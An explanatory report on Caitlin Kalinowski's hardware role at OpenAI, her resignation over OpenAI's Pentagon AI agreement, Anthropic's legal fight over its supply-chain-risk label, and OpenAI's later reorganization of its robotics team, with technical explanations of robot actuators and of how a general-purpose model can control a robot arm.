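On 4 November 2024, Kalinowski announced on LinkedIn and X that she was joining OpenAI "to lead robotics and consumer hardware." In the post, quoted in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Names Meta Augmented Reality Vet Caitlin Kalinowski to Head Robotics Project*, she said she would "initially focus on OpenAI's robotics work and partnerships." PYMNTS took this to mean that she would oversee the company's robotics effort. Digital Trends concluded that the job was in robotics and not necessarily in AI gadgets, though she had described robotics only as her initial focus. Other outlets speculated that she would work with Jony Ive, who was already developing a device with OpenAI.

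OpenAI described her role on 9 March 2026, two days after she resigned. In the text The Decoder published, the company said she "was not the head of all robotics" and had been responsible for "hardware and operational topics" within the Robotics Division. It added that she wasn't a researcher and hadn't led Robotics Engineering.

That last point is puzzling, because people who design robot hardware are engineers. OpenAI presumably meant a different group, perhaps the one that wrote the robots' software, but it didn't explain what the group did or who led it.

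Both descriptions come from interested parties. People tend to describe a new job generously when they announce it, and OpenAI had a reason to make her sound less important because it was responding to a senior employee's public criticism. Still, OpenAI listed specific duties and named two division heads, details its own staff could easily have contradicted if they were wrong.

### Did the job shrink?

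"Lead robotics and consumer hardware" is ambiguous. Kalinowski may have meant that she would lead hardware for both robots and consumers. In that case, her announcement fits most of OpenAI's later description, and she lost only consumer hardware. If she meant robotics as a whole, she either lost authority over the researchers or never had it.

The best evidence that Kalinowski never ran the whole robotics program comes from Goldman (2026), who wrote in *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about surveillance and autonomous weapons* that OpenAI hired her to lead hardware under Aditya Ramesh, a vice president of research. Goldman was writing in March 2026, though, and may have assumed that the reporting lines that month were the same in 2024. The program's history also suggests that she was hired to lead only hardware. OpenAI had started hiring robotics researchers about half a year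 before she arrived, but it lacked someone who knew how to build machines.

The phrase "robotics work and partnerships," however, covers more than hardware. In November 2024 OpenAI still planned to work with robot makers and had little robot hardware of its own. Kalinowski may have started with a broad job in a small program, then concentrated on hardware as the program grew and Figure ended its partnership with OpenAI.

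The consumer half of her job clearly moved to a separate Consumer Hardware Division, which Peter Welinder headed by 9 March 2026. The change probably came in 2025, when OpenAI bought io, Ive's device startup, but the company's statement gave no creation date for either division.

Her formal titles reveal only a little about what she ran. A 2025 HumanX conference listing gives her title as "Member of Technical Staff, Product and Hardware," while the board biography on VectorShift, written after she left, describes her focus as AI and robotics. Her job may have stopped including consumer products after the conference, but these are short labels written for different audiences, and "product" could also refer to a robot. When she resigned, she wrote that she cared deeply about the Robotics team, and she didn't mention consumer devices.

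### What news outlets called her

The first Reuters story, *OpenAI Robotics head resigns after deal with Pentagon* (Brettell, 2026), called Kalinowski "head of robotics and consumer hardware," nearly the wording of her own announcement. In a later version, *OpenAI Hardware Leader Resigns After Deal With Pentagon*, Brettell wrote that Kalinowski "oversaw hardware." A reprint of that version has no correction note, though reprints sometimes omit them.

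On the morning of 8 March, Engadget changed "head of robotics" to "robotics hardware lead" in *OpenAI's robotics hardware lead resigns following deal with the Department of Defense* (2026) and added a dated correction note. OpenAI's statement came a day later, so the company may already have been contacting newsrooms individually, but Engadget didn't explain what had prompted the change. OpenAI also told Engadget that it had no plans to replace Kalinowski. The Decoder put OpenAI's statement above its article and left the original text unchanged, including the phrase "hardware and robotics chief."

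Several other outlets gave her a larger role than OpenAI did:

- The Next Web's *OpenAI’s robotics chief quits over the Pentagon deal* (2026) called her the company's most senior hardware executive and wrote that she had joined to lead its "robotics and consumer hardware division." By OpenAI's account these were two divisions in March 2026, and she headed neither.
- AFP's *OpenAI senior robotics exec resigns over Pentagon deal* (2026) called her the "top robotics executive."
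- Gizmodo called her the leader of the robotics division.
- Daily Sabah's *OpenAI's hardware research leader quits after Pentagon deal* (2026) had the narrower "oversaw hardware" but also called her a leading AI researcher. Descriptions like this may be why OpenAI bothered to deny that she was one.

Fast Company's article, which also appears on QOSHE as *‘This was about principle, not people’* (2026), described Kalinowski in terms close to OpenAI's, as overseeing hardware within the robotics division. Goldman wrote in Fortune that Kalinowski had led "hardware and robotics operations teams," and Oreskovic (2026) repeated that description in Fortune's 9 March newsletter, *A high profile OpenAI departure points straight at the Pentagon deal*. Goldman's story first appeared on 7 March, so unless Fortune revised it later, the magazine used the narrower description before OpenAI released its statement.

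Her title affected how people judged her criticism. Gizmodo treated her leadership of robotics as a reason to take her remark about lethal autonomy seriously. Someone who ran only the hardware would still know a lot about how a machine can harm a person. But the Pentagon agreement was about putting AI models on classified networks, and neither description of her job includes government contracts or the models.

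### Hiring and operations

Hiring is the best-documented part of her work. In January 2025, Kalinowski advertised the new program's first hardware jobs, in sensing and mechanical design. According to Michigan Public's summary of her LinkedIn profile, she built the robotics organization as it grew and hired for AI connected with "physical infrastructure and machinery." That phrase is probably a paraphrase of "physical AI," but it could cover more than robots.

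Sensing and mechanical design are sensible places to start, because a robot arm can place its hand only as accurately as it can measure and hold its joints. Suppose that a shoulder joint is off by 0.1 degrees, through a sensor error or some looseness in the gears, and the hand is 70 cm away. The hand then misses its target by

700 mm × tan 0.1° ≈ 1.2 mm,

which is enough to miss a USB socket. Errors in the other joints add to this. A model can use camera images to correct some of the error, but it has an easier job if the arm goes where the software sends it.

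"Operational topics" is less clear. If it included data collection at the San Francisco lab, most of the people in the program may have worked under Kalinowski, since the data collectors TMTPost reported seem to have far outnumbered the engineers. Her job would then have been much bigger than "hardware and operational topics" suggests. But the advertisement in which OpenAI assigned data collection to an operations manager appeared after she left, and it doesn't describe how the team worked under her. Operations could also have meant purchasing, lab space and schedules.

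### The search for American suppliers

On 15 January 2026, less than two months before Kalinowski resigned, OpenAI invited American manufacturers to make parts for its consumer devices, data centers and robots. It announced the search in *Strengthening the US AI supply chain through domestic manufacturing* (2026). OpenAI's *Request for Proposals (RFP) U.S. Hardware Manufacturing* (2026) sets a goal of moving significant portions of the company's hardware manufacturing to the United States over ten years. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't indicate how much it intended to spend.

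The robotics list is close to a parts list for a robot's joints. It includes motors, permanent magnets, precision bearings, gearboxes, power electronics and complete actuators. It also includes strain wave gears, which many robot arms use because they are compact and have very little looseness.

In a strain wave gear, a flexible cup with teeth on the outside sits within a rigid ring that has slightly more teeth on the inside. The motor turns an oval plug in the cup, which presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. With 200 teeth on the cup and 202 on the ring, each turn of the motor moves the cup by only two teeth. The joint therefore turns once for every

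200 / (202 − 200) = 100

turns of the motor. A motor spinning 3,000 times a minute turns the joint 30 times a minute, with up to 100 times the turning force, minus losses to friction.

For consumer devices, OpenAI also asked for factories that could do final assembly and testing. It didn't ask for that under robotics, which suggests it wanted good parts but wasn't yet looking for a factory to build finished robots. That fits a program whose main reported activity was still collecting data with robot arms made by another company.

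It isn't clear whether Kalinowski had any part in the search for suppliers. Neither OpenAI document names her, and manufacturers had to send their proposals to a Hardware Supply Chain team, which may or may not have belonged to her organization. As the person responsible for robot hardware, she is the obvious candidate to have decided which robot parts to ask for, but nobody has confirmed that she did. She had already left when initial proposals were due in June 2026, and OpenAI planned to choose suppliers in March 2027, a year after her departure.

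### Who ran what in March 2026

The table combines OpenAI's statement with its request to manufacturers.

| Part of OpenAI | Who ran it |
| --- | --- |
| Robotics Division | Aditya Ramesh |
| Hardware and operations within the Robotics Division | Caitlin Kalinowski, until 7 March |
| Robotics Engineering | Not public, but not Kalinowski |
| Consumer Hardware Division | Peter Welinder |
| Hardware Supply Chain team | Not public |

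Ramesh, the head of robotics, was a researcher who also led work on AI that simulates the physical world, while Kalinowski supplied the machines. Goldman's account implies that she reported to Ramesh, though there may have been a manager between them. The arrangement didn't last long, since OpenAI had broken up the separate robotics team by November 2026, according to Shao.

OpenAI hasn't disclosed how many people worked for Kalinowski or what they designed. Her work at Apple led to patents, and her work at OpenAI may eventually too. The US patent office normally publishes an application 18 months after the company files it, so an application from her last week at OpenAI would stay confidential until about September 2027.

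## Why did she resign, and where did she go?

Kalinowski resigned because she thought OpenAI had announced its Pentagon agreement before settling the limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons. She left eight days after the company reached the agreement and five days after it published an amendment. In August 2026 she reportedly joined Anthropic, which had turned down the Pentagon's terms.

### From the Pentagon's demand to her resignation

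Among developers of the most advanced AI models, Anthropic was the first to put its models on the U.S. government's classified networks, as its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026). (The Department of War is the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department.) Defense agencies used Anthropic's Claude for work including intelligence analysis and simulations.

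In early 2026 the Pentagon and Anthropic were negotiating new terms of use for Claude. The Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful purposes," according to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), while Anthropic insisted on exceptions for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth argued that the department needed to be free to use commercial AI in any lawful operation, Michigan Public reported.

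They disagreed about uses that are legal now or might become legal later. A lawful-use clause lets the customer do anything the law doesn't forbid, while Anthropic's exceptions would have applied even to legal uses.

Amodei refused the Pentagon's terms on Thursday, 26 February. Fortune's *Dario Amodei says he cannot in good conscience bow to Pentagon’s demands* (2026) reported that he supported military uses of AI in general but said the latest contract language had "made virtually no progress" on either exception. According to his statement, which a forum also hosts as *Anthropic statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions*, the Pentagon threatened to remove Claude from its systems, to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, and to force the company to drop its safeguards under the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets the president direct private industry for national defense.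 Amodei said no American company had ever been labeled a supply-chain risk. He called the last two threats contradictory, because one treated Anthropic as a danger and the other treated Claude as essential.

Hegseth had given Anthropic until 5:01 p.m. on Friday, 27 February, according to Venable's *Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Declaration Raises Federal Contractor Concerns* (2026). Anthropic didn't give way. President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk. He wrote that nobody who did business with the military could do business with Anthropic. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Designated Supply Chain Risk, Loses US Work in AI Feud* (2026), published half an hour after the deadline, reported that Anthropic had six months to hand its work over to another provider.

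OpenAI reached its own agreement that same Friday, according to *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which it published the next day. Goldman wrote that the agreement came soon after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. If the agreement came after the deadline, it came less than seven hours later.

Some OpenAI employees and outside observers complained that the company had stepped in where a rival had refused. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later acknowledged that the rollout looked "opportunistic." Engadget reported that he also said he would amend the agreement to prohibit spying on Americans. OpenAI published the added language on 2 March. Kalinowski announced her resignation on X and LinkedIn on 7 March.

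### What she objected to

In her resignation post, Kalinowski accepted that AI has "an important role in national security." But in her view, spying on Americans with no judge overseeing it and letting machines kill without a person's approval were "lines that deserved more deliberation than they got." She added that her decision was "about principle, not people" and that she deeply respected Altman and the team.

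Her wording is narrower than many of the headlines about it. Her two examples were surveillance without a judge's oversight and automated weapons that use force without human authorization, so she wasn't objecting to all surveillance or all automated weapons. She didn't oppose military work as such, and she already sat on the board of Axon, the Taser maker. She also didn't claim in the post that the agreement allowed either practice.

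In a reply to another post, which Engadget quoted, she added that the "announcement was rushed without the guardrails defined" and called this a "governance concern first and foremost." By governance she presumably meant how OpenAI makes decisions, including who must approve such an agreement and what the company must settle before announcing it. Someone could agree with her about that and still think the final contract was acceptable.

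Her complaint resembles her hardware rule about settling the non-negotiables first. A company can change a contract far more easily than a steel mold, but the Pentagon has to agree to the change, and OpenAI had less leverage after announcing it would supply the models.

The public evidence about OpenAI's deliberations is limited. The company said it had earlier held back from classified work because its safeguards weren't ready, and had been working hard on them since. That suggests the technical preparation took months, or at least longer than a single evening. But preparing safeguards is different from deciding which uses to forbid, and OpenAI didn't say in its post who had reviewed the terms. Kalinowski didn't say who should have reviewed them either. She ran robot hardware and operations, so she may not have seen the negotiations.

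### How OpenAI defended the agreement

After she resigned, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that the agreement created "a workable path" for responsible national security uses of AI and made clear the company's red lines, "no domestic surveillance and no autonomous weapons." The spokesperson also acknowledged people's strong views and promised that the company would keep talking with employees, government, civil society and communities around the world.

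OpenAI had given its full defense a week earlier, in its post of 28 February. It listed three red lines, which barred the Pentagon from using its technology for mass domestic surveillance, for directing autonomous weapons, or for high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" (scoring citizens on their behavior). It also described several layers of protection.

The models are deployed only in the cloud, not on edge devices, which are computers inside equipment such as drones. OpenAI argued that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on board, and that its models therefore couldn't power one.

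This argument has some merit, because an enemy can jam a radio link and a distant model responds slowly. Suppose that sending an image to the data center and getting an answer takes half a second. A drone flying at 20 meters per second travels 10 meters in that time, so the model couldn't steer it between trees. But the delay hardly matters if the model is choosing which building to attack, and a much simpler program on the drone could then fly it there. Keeping the models in the cloud makes it hard for them to pilot a weapon, but they could still select its targets unless another safeguard prevented it.

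OpenAI calls the protections around its models the **safety stack**. It kept full control of them and said it wouldn't supply models without safety training or with their "guardrails off." It would also run classifiers, programs that check how people are using a model and flag forbidden uses. OpenAI said this would let it verify for itself that nobody crossed its red lines.

Classifiers would probably catch an explicit request to build a file on an American politician. They would have more trouble with a request to find which phones on two lists had been in the same place, because that request looks the same whether the phones belong to foreign soldiers or American protesters.

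OpenAI engineers and safety researchers with security clearances would be involved, with the engineers helping the government use the models. These employees might know the purpose of a request that a classifier couldn't judge. OpenAI didn't say whether they could stop a particular operation.

OpenAI's contract requires the Pentagon to follow a list of policies and existing laws, and OpenAI could end it if the government broke the terms. The company said it didn't expect that to happen.

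OpenAI also said that the current standards would still apply if the government changed the rules, because the contract refers to surveillance and weapons rules as they exist today. The published language only partly supports this. It gives a date, 25 January 2023, for the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons. But another clause refers to whatever "law, regulation, or Department policy requires human control," without a date, and the surveillance terms refer to "applicable laws." Unless an unpublished clause fixes their meaning, a government lawyer could argue that these phrases include later changes to the law.

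OpenAI claimed that its agreement had more guardrails than any previous one for classified AI, including Anthropic's, but it didn't quote Anthropic's contract, so readers couldn't check. On the main point of the dispute, though, OpenAI accepted wording that Anthropic had refused, which lets the Pentagon use the models "for all lawful purposes." OpenAI relied on technical controls and existing law to enforce much the same limits that Anthropic had wanted as exceptions.

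OpenAI did try to help its rival. It opposed the supply-chain label and asked the government to resolve the dispute with Anthropic and offer every AI company the same terms.

### What the amendment changed

The 2 March amendment added to the contract's surveillance terms, and OpenAI described it as additional language, so the original clauses presumably still apply.

| Subject | Terms published on 28 February | Change announced on 2 March |
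| --- | --- | --- |
| Permitted use | All lawful purposes | None |
| Monitoring Americans | No "unconstrained monitoring" of their private information | No intentional domestic surveillance |
| Personal data bought from companies | Not mentioned | The surveillance ban covers it |
| Pentagon intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA) | Not excluded | Would need a new agreement |
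| Domestic law enforcement | Only where the law allows | None |
| Autonomous weapons | The AI may not direct them independently where existing rules require human control | None |
| Other high-stakes decisions | The AI may not make them where the same rules require human approval | None |

The original ban on monitoring was weak because it covered only "unconstrained" monitoring. Read literally, that wording would allow monitoring under almost any constraint, including one the Pentagon wrote itself. The contract also required agencies to follow the Fourth Amendment, which protects people from unreasonable searches, and the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, under which a special court approves much of the intelligence surveillance inside the United States. But it also cited Executive Order 12333, a set of presidential rules for intelligence work that lets agencies collect a great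 deal abroad without asking a judge.

The new language goes much further by covering personal data that the government buys. In 2018 the Supreme Court ruled that police generally need a warrant to get a person's long-term location history from a phone company, but government agencies have bought location data from commercial brokers without one. AI models make this data more useful because they can search millions of records for patterns that no analyst would have time to find. Buying data is one of the easiest ways to avoid needing a judge's approval, so this part of the amendment comes closest to addressing Kalinowski's concern about judicial oversight.

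Some gaps remain. The ban applies only to intentional or deliberate surveillance. If an agency monitors a foreigner abroad and an American writes to that person, the agency collects the American's messages without targeting the American. The phrase "consistent with applicable laws" could mean either that the law is the reason for the ban or that the ban goes only as far as the law does. OpenAI said the Pentagon had affirmed that the NSA was excluded, but the exclusion isn't in the two clauses that OpenAI published.

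Still, the amendment largely addresses her point about surveillance. It doesn't require a warrant, but it bans deliberate domestic surveillance, which is stricter, at least on its face, than requiring a judge's approval.

It doesn't address her other example, lethal autonomy. She objected to the use of lethal force without human authorization, but the contract requires human control only where another rule already does. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, 3000.09, calls for appropriate human judgment over the use of force and, as the contract notes, for rigorous testing, but it doesn't require a person to approve every attack. The contract could therefore allow a weapon that Kalinowski would consider unacceptable, as long as Pentagon policy allowed it.

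OpenAI's stated red line is stricter than this clause, since it rules out any use of the company's technology to direct autonomous weapons. The company said it was confident that its technical safeguards, the contract and the law would together prevent such use. If so, the weak clause may never matter. But the red line binds the Pentagon only as far as the contract or the technology enforces it.

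Her complaint was about the process, so no amendment could answer it, and the timing of this one supports her. Three days after reaching the agreement, OpenAI had to strengthen its terms on one of the two issues that had just ended Anthropic's talks. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had shared its commitment against domestic surveillance throughout, and that the new text only made this explicit. Even if so, the limit wasn't clear when the company announced the agreement, which is roughly what Kalinowski meant by guardrails that weren't "defined." She was probably right about the announcement, but it's harder to know whether more deliberation would have produced a better contract, because the Pentagon had just punished Anthropic for insisting on firmer limits.

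### Did the agreement cover robots?

The published terms don't mention any robot hardware. They cover AI models that run in the cloud, and OpenAI specifically excluded edge devices, which would include the computer inside a robot. There is no public evidence that OpenAI planned to supply her team's machines to the military.

But the separation isn't complete. The contract's testing requirement applies to any AI in "autonomous and semi-autonomous systems," which include drones and ground robots. OpenAI also told Shao in November 2026 that its general-purpose models, including GPT-6 Astra, could now be used directly in robotics. In March, robots seemed to need their own specialized AI. If a general-purpose model can control a robot, the terms for supplying such models to the military matter more to robotics than they did when she resigned. However, a model in the cloud could control a robot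 only if the robot has a reliable connection.

### What happened to the agreement and to Anthropic

OpenAI said it would join a working group that the Pentagon planned to set up with leaders from AI companies, cloud providers and the Pentagon's policy and operational staff. Because the Pentagon uses OpenAI's models on classified networks, outsiders can't tell how it has used them or whether the company's safeguards have blocked anything.

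OpenAI appears to have grown closer to the defense establishment. In November 2026 it hired former Army Secretary Dan Driscoll, two months after he left the Pentagon. Rogelberg (2026), in *OpenAI’s hiring of former Army Secretary just 2 months after Pentagon resignation*, described the hire as part of a trend toward defense projects. Gwanhoo Lee, a professor at American University, told her that Driscoll's new role could raise conflict-of-interest concerns. One hire is weak evidence about the agreement itself, but it would be an odd choice for a company that wanted to leave military work.

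Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
| --- | --- |
| 9 March | Anthropic asks a federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, to review the supply-chain label |
| 26 March | Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocks the wider ban on Claude |
| 8 April | The D.C. Circuit declines to suspend the label while it reviews the case |
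| 19 May | Two of the three D.C. Circuit judges appear skeptical of Anthropic at a hearing |
| By 28 August | A federal judge blocks the Pentagon's blacklist |
| By 3 September | The Pentagon still classes Anthropic as a supply-chain risk |

The Washington case concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. A company excluded under that law has 60 days to petition the D.C. Circuit, as Hickey (2026) explained in *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon’s Supply Chain Risk Determination*. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic loses bid to block Pentagon’s ‘supply chain risk’ designation* (2026) noted that the Washington judges were far more sympathetic to the Pentagon than Lin was, who had criticized it in a 43-page ruling.

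The Washington judges accepted that Anthropic would probably "suffer some irreparable harm" and promised to work quickly, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026). At the May hearing, two of them questioned whether a court could second-guess Hegseth on the matter at all, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported.

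After the April decision, Anthropic couldn't take Defense Department contracts but could work with other agencies. MeriTalk reported that defense contractors could use Claude as long as they kept it out of their Pentagon work. This restriction was much narrower than the ban on all commercial activity that Hegseth had announced in February.

The dispute continued after the August ruling. Axios expected the government to appeal, and Anthropic was still fighting the separate label in Washington. That may be why the Pentagon kept listing Anthropic as a risk, as OECD's *Pentagon Maintains Anthropic as Supply Chain Risk Despite Legal Ruling* (2026) reported. But the OECD's summary is AI-generated and doesn't make clear which label the Pentagon was relying on.

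### Her move to Anthropic

When she resigned, Kalinowski wrote that she was taking a little time off but remained focused on "responsible physical AI." About five months later, on 11 August 2026, the Chinese technology site IT168, citing The Information and Fortune, reported that she had joined Anthropic.

She probably joined Anthropic, but the details are uncertain. 钟 didn't describe her job there and called her the former head of OpenAI's robotics business, a description close to the one OpenAI had disputed. Daily News' *Former OpenAI Robotics Head Caitlin Kalinowski Joins Anthropic*, a short and apparently automated summary, adds that she joined the technical staff "to conduct research." Both accounts may come from the same original report.

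The research claim needs particular caution because Kalinowski's career was in hardware, and OpenAI stressed in its statement to The Decoder that she was not a researcher there. The "technical staff" label could cover designing hardware, managing people or something else, so it would be premature to call her Anthropic's head of robotics or to conclude from her arrival that the company is building a robot.

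Anthropic did release its first physical AI product that month. The Model Hardware Standard, which Forlini described in Fortune on 27 August, connects AI models to equipment such as microscopes and factory machines. It gives different devices a shared set of commands, such as "read," so a model doesn't need a custom connection to each one. Anthropic said this cuts the time needed to connect a device from weeks or months to hours or minutes, although some older equipment has no programming interface to connect to.

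The standard works with Claude and other companies' models. Anthropic developed it with the Janelia Research Campus, a biomedical research center in Virginia, and the partners include two robot makers, Universal Robots and Doosan Robotics.

A hardware engineer interested in physical AI would have plenty to do on such a project, but Forlini quoted Anthropic employees Alek Kemeny and Jonah Cool and didn't mention Kalinowski. Some laboratories and manufacturers had received early access during development, so the work must have been well under way by the time Kalinowski arrived. At most, the release shows that Anthropic had work in her field.

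Joining Anthropic was consistent with both her objections to the Pentagon agreement and her view that AI has a role in national security. The company had worked extensively with the military but had lost government business over surveillance and autonomous weapons, the two subjects in her resignation post.

Neither account of the move gives her reasons, but many other OpenAI employees had also gone to Anthropic. A February 2026 report by the data company SignalFire, which 钟 cited, found that OpenAI engineers were eight times as likely to move to Anthropic as Anthropic engineers were to move to OpenAI. The data must largely predate the Pentagon agreement, so engineers already had other reasons to prefer Anthropic, and Kalinowski may have shared some of them.

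## What became of OpenAI's robotics team after she left?

OpenAI kept expanding its robotics program for about six months after Kalinowski resigned, then broke up the separate team in November 2026. The researchers joined the company's main research team, and the hardware engineers joined its Applied organization. OpenAI said it still meant to build a humanoid. It said it reorganized because GPT-6 Astra, a general-purpose model it had released in September, could control robots directly. Outside experiments largely support that claim, although Astra was also slow, expensive and clumsy at precise work. Kalinowski's exit probably had little to do with the reorganization.

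### From simulated worlds to OpenAI Robotics

OpenAI signed for 200,000 square feet of Bay Area space for robotics in March 2026, the month Kalinowski left, according to 数智前线's *Astra冲击波与具身行业的50天* (2026). A deal that size usually takes months, so OpenAI had probably planned the expansion before she left.

On 31 May, Sam Altman announced that the company was hiring for OpenAI Robotics. 宋 (2026), in *OpenAI撤销机器人团队*, counted 19 openings. They covered hardware, operations, systems and machine learning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI starts with infrastructure robots*. The first robots would help specialists build infrastructure. This is probably easier than starting in homes, because trained workers can keep their distance from a machine and often repeat the same job. In the long term, OpenAI imagined "everyone having a personal robot doing anything they need." The Decoder thought this was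 likely many years away and suspected that OpenAI might mainly want training data and new approaches to AI.

Altman said the robotics team had grown out of Aditya Ramesh's research program on world simulation, which also absorbed the Sora team after OpenAI shut down its video app. A world simulation model predicts what will happen next in a scene. If *oₜ* is what a robot's cameras see at one moment and *aₜ* is what the robot does, the model estimates

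*p*(*oₜ₊₁* | *oₜ*, *aₜ*),

the probability of each possible next view. Software can then try several movements in the model and pick the one with the best predicted result, without breaking any real cups.

Sora generated video from written descriptions, not robot commands, but OpenAI's data lab could have supplied the missing training data. The model would learn how objects move from ordinary video, and how a robot arm affects them from a much smaller set of robot recordings. OpenAI doesn't seem to have carried out this plan. According to 宋, it skipped distillation, the step of training a smaller, faster model to reproduce what its large internal video model had learned.

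宋 also wrote that the team lasted only 166 days, counting from Altman's announcement to Fortune's report of its end. That count starts too late, because OpenAI had been rebuilding its robotics team since 2024 and already had a Robotics Division under Ramesh by March 2026.

### The plan for a humanoid

By September, OpenAI was planning to make a humanoid robot, as 机器之心 reported in *机器人领域的OpenAI，竟然是OpenAI自己？* (2026). Altman confirmed in October that the company was building one and said its "brain" was harder to create than its body, according to Parvez's *OpenAI Is Building A Humanoid Robot* (2026).

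未尽研究's *2027年，不让通用模型控制机器人，不算前沿AI* (2026) reported that Altman expected to show something impressive in 2027. A demonstration needs only one robot that works under conditions its makers choose. OpenAI could do that with a prototype, before any of the validation builds that lead to volume manufacturing, so 2027 isn't a product release date.

OpenAI was hiring heavily at the time. In September it offered base salaries of up to $500,000 for some robotics jobs, according to 凤凰网科技's *刚开出330万元年薪抢人，OpenAI突然撤销机器人团队，行业要变天了！* (2026).

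### What OpenAI disbanded

On 13 November, Shao reported in Fortune that OpenAI had disbanded the stand-alone robotics team, and the company confirmed it. The robotics researchers joined the main research team under Mark Chen, the chief research officer. The applied robotics and hardware teams moved to Applied, a larger organization under OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

The change seems to have been sudden. OpenAI had registered a booth at that week's Conference on Robot Learning (CoRL) in Austin, but Shao found it empty, with no logo. Robotics jobs paying up to $485,000 were still on the company's website two days later, according to 宋.

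OpenAI told Shao that it was trying to speed up its work on robots and remained committed to general-purpose ones. *OpenAI组织调整，解散机器人团队* (钟, 2026) reported a post on X in which David Schnurr, an OpenAI engineer, said that robotics research was continuing and that 15 related jobs were open. Those jobs made up less than 2% of OpenAI's more than 800 openings, but a company that wanted to leave robotics wouldn't normally advertise any robotics jobs.

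It isn't clear where Ramesh ended up. As a vice president of research, he would most naturally have followed the researchers into Chen's organization, where he would no longer have had a robotics division to run. It's also unclear what happened to the data lab. OpenAI assigned the research, applied and hardware teams to new bosses, and the roughly 100 people who had been recording demonstrations in January could have belonged to any of those teams.

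OpenAI said it made the change because its general-purpose models had overtaken the plan to build on Sora. Guanya Shi, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University who had heard about the reorganization before Shao's story, took it as a sign that OpenAI saw robotics as "no longer a special problem." On this view, robotics is one more use for a general model, like programming or legal work.

Money may also have contributed. OpenAI reportedly had an operating loss of $10.9 billion in its latest quarter and was preparing for a possible stock market listing in early 2027. Altman had told staff the year before to give up "side quests," and OpenAI had already dropped Sora to free computing power for its main products. A separate robotics team that trains its own large models also needs a lot of computing power, which is harder to justify if the main model can already move a robot.

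Other companies were still investing in robotics. 宋 noted that NEURA, a robot maker, had announced up to $1.4 billion in funding, and that Figure, OpenAI's former partner, had arranged to use as many as 100,000 graphics processors to train its robot models. OpenAI was therefore making its own bet on how to build the AI that controls robots, rather than joining an industry-wide retreat.

### How a vision-language-action model moves a robot

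Robot software often has a slow layer that decides what to do and a fast layer that decides how to move. A language model might turn "clear the table" into "pick up the cup," and a vision-language-action model would then work out the movements. *An Unexpected Robot Policy* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that the fast layer in Figure's Helix system runs 200 times a second.

One influential vision-language-action model is π₀, from the startup Physical Intelligence. It works roughly like this:

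1. **Reading the scene.** A model that has already learned from images and text on the web takes in the camera images and the instruction.
2. **Generating a movement.** A smaller network, the action expert, starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of commands for the joints.
3. **Moving.** The robot carries out the sequence, the cameras take new pictures, and the process repeats.

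The second step uses a method called flow matching. During training, the software takes an operator's recorded movement *A* and some random noise *ε*, and mixes them:

*A_τ* = *τA* + (1 − *τ*)*ε*,

where *τ* is between 0 and 1. The network sees the mixture and learns to predict *A* − *ε*, the direction from the noise toward the real movement. On the robot, it starts from pure noise and takes small steps in the direction it predicts.

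This avoids a problem with the simplest form of behavioral cloning, which minimizes squared error. If half the operators reached around a vase on the left and half on the right, the prediction with the smallest squared error would be the average path, which runs into the vase. A network that starts from random noise can go around either side, depending on the noise.

Some newer systems are world action models, which predict future images along with the robot's movements. OpenAI's plan to build on Sora took the same general approach. Both types still need recordings of robots and tend to do badly on tasks that differ much from those recorded.

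### How a general-purpose model does it

GPT-6 Astra came out on 3 September. The following week, Thijs Simonian, who worked on robotics at OpenAI, connected it to an SO-101 robot arm (about $150) with some paintbrushes and asked it to copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) describes the result as astonishingly good after five iterations.

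Zhang and colleagues tested this kind of control systematically, in a simulator with two robot arms. They let Astra choose every target for the arms and allowed no other trained model between it and the robot. Each attempt went as follows:

1. Astra receives three camera images, the positions of both hands, and a written description of the task and how the simulator scores it. It gets no measurement of depth, so it has to judge distances from the pictures.
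2. It reasons about the scene and then either names a new position, angle or grip for one or both hands, or gives up.
3. Ordinary software checks that the arm can reach the target, works out the joint angles, and plans a path, which the robot follows at 25 commands per second.
4. Astra receives new images and a report of how far the hand ended up from its target. It can repeat the process up to 100 times.

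Working out the joint angles takes only geometry. For an arm with two segments of lengths *a* and *b*, the elbow has to bend away from straight by an angle *θ* to put the hand at distance *d* from the shoulder, where

cos *θ* = (*d*² − *a*² − *b*²) / 2*ab*.

With two 30 cm segments and a target 42 cm away, *θ* is about 91 degrees. Real arms have more joints, but the model still doesn't have to learn this calculation, so its training can focus on where the hand should go.

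Zhang and colleagues didn't fine-tune Astra on robot data, but OpenAI may have included some in the model's original training. The result therefore doesn't prove that a model can learn to control robots from text and ordinary images alone. If Astra was trained on recordings from the San Francisco lab, the people who collected them helped train the model that made a separate robotics team seem unnecessary.

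### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues ran Astra 50 times on each of 42 tasks from the RoboDojo benchmark and compared its results with those published for 40 robot-specific models. Astra had the highest average success rate, 22.5%, followed by a model called DM0.5 with 19.3%.

| Type of task | GPT-6 Astra | DM0.5 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Generalization | 30.5% | 11.0% |
| Precision | 4.0% | 16.8% |
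| Long sequences of steps | 8.3% | 19.5% |
| Memory | 38.7% | 47.4% |
| Open-ended instructions | 31.0% | 2.1% |
| Average | 22.5% | 19.3% |

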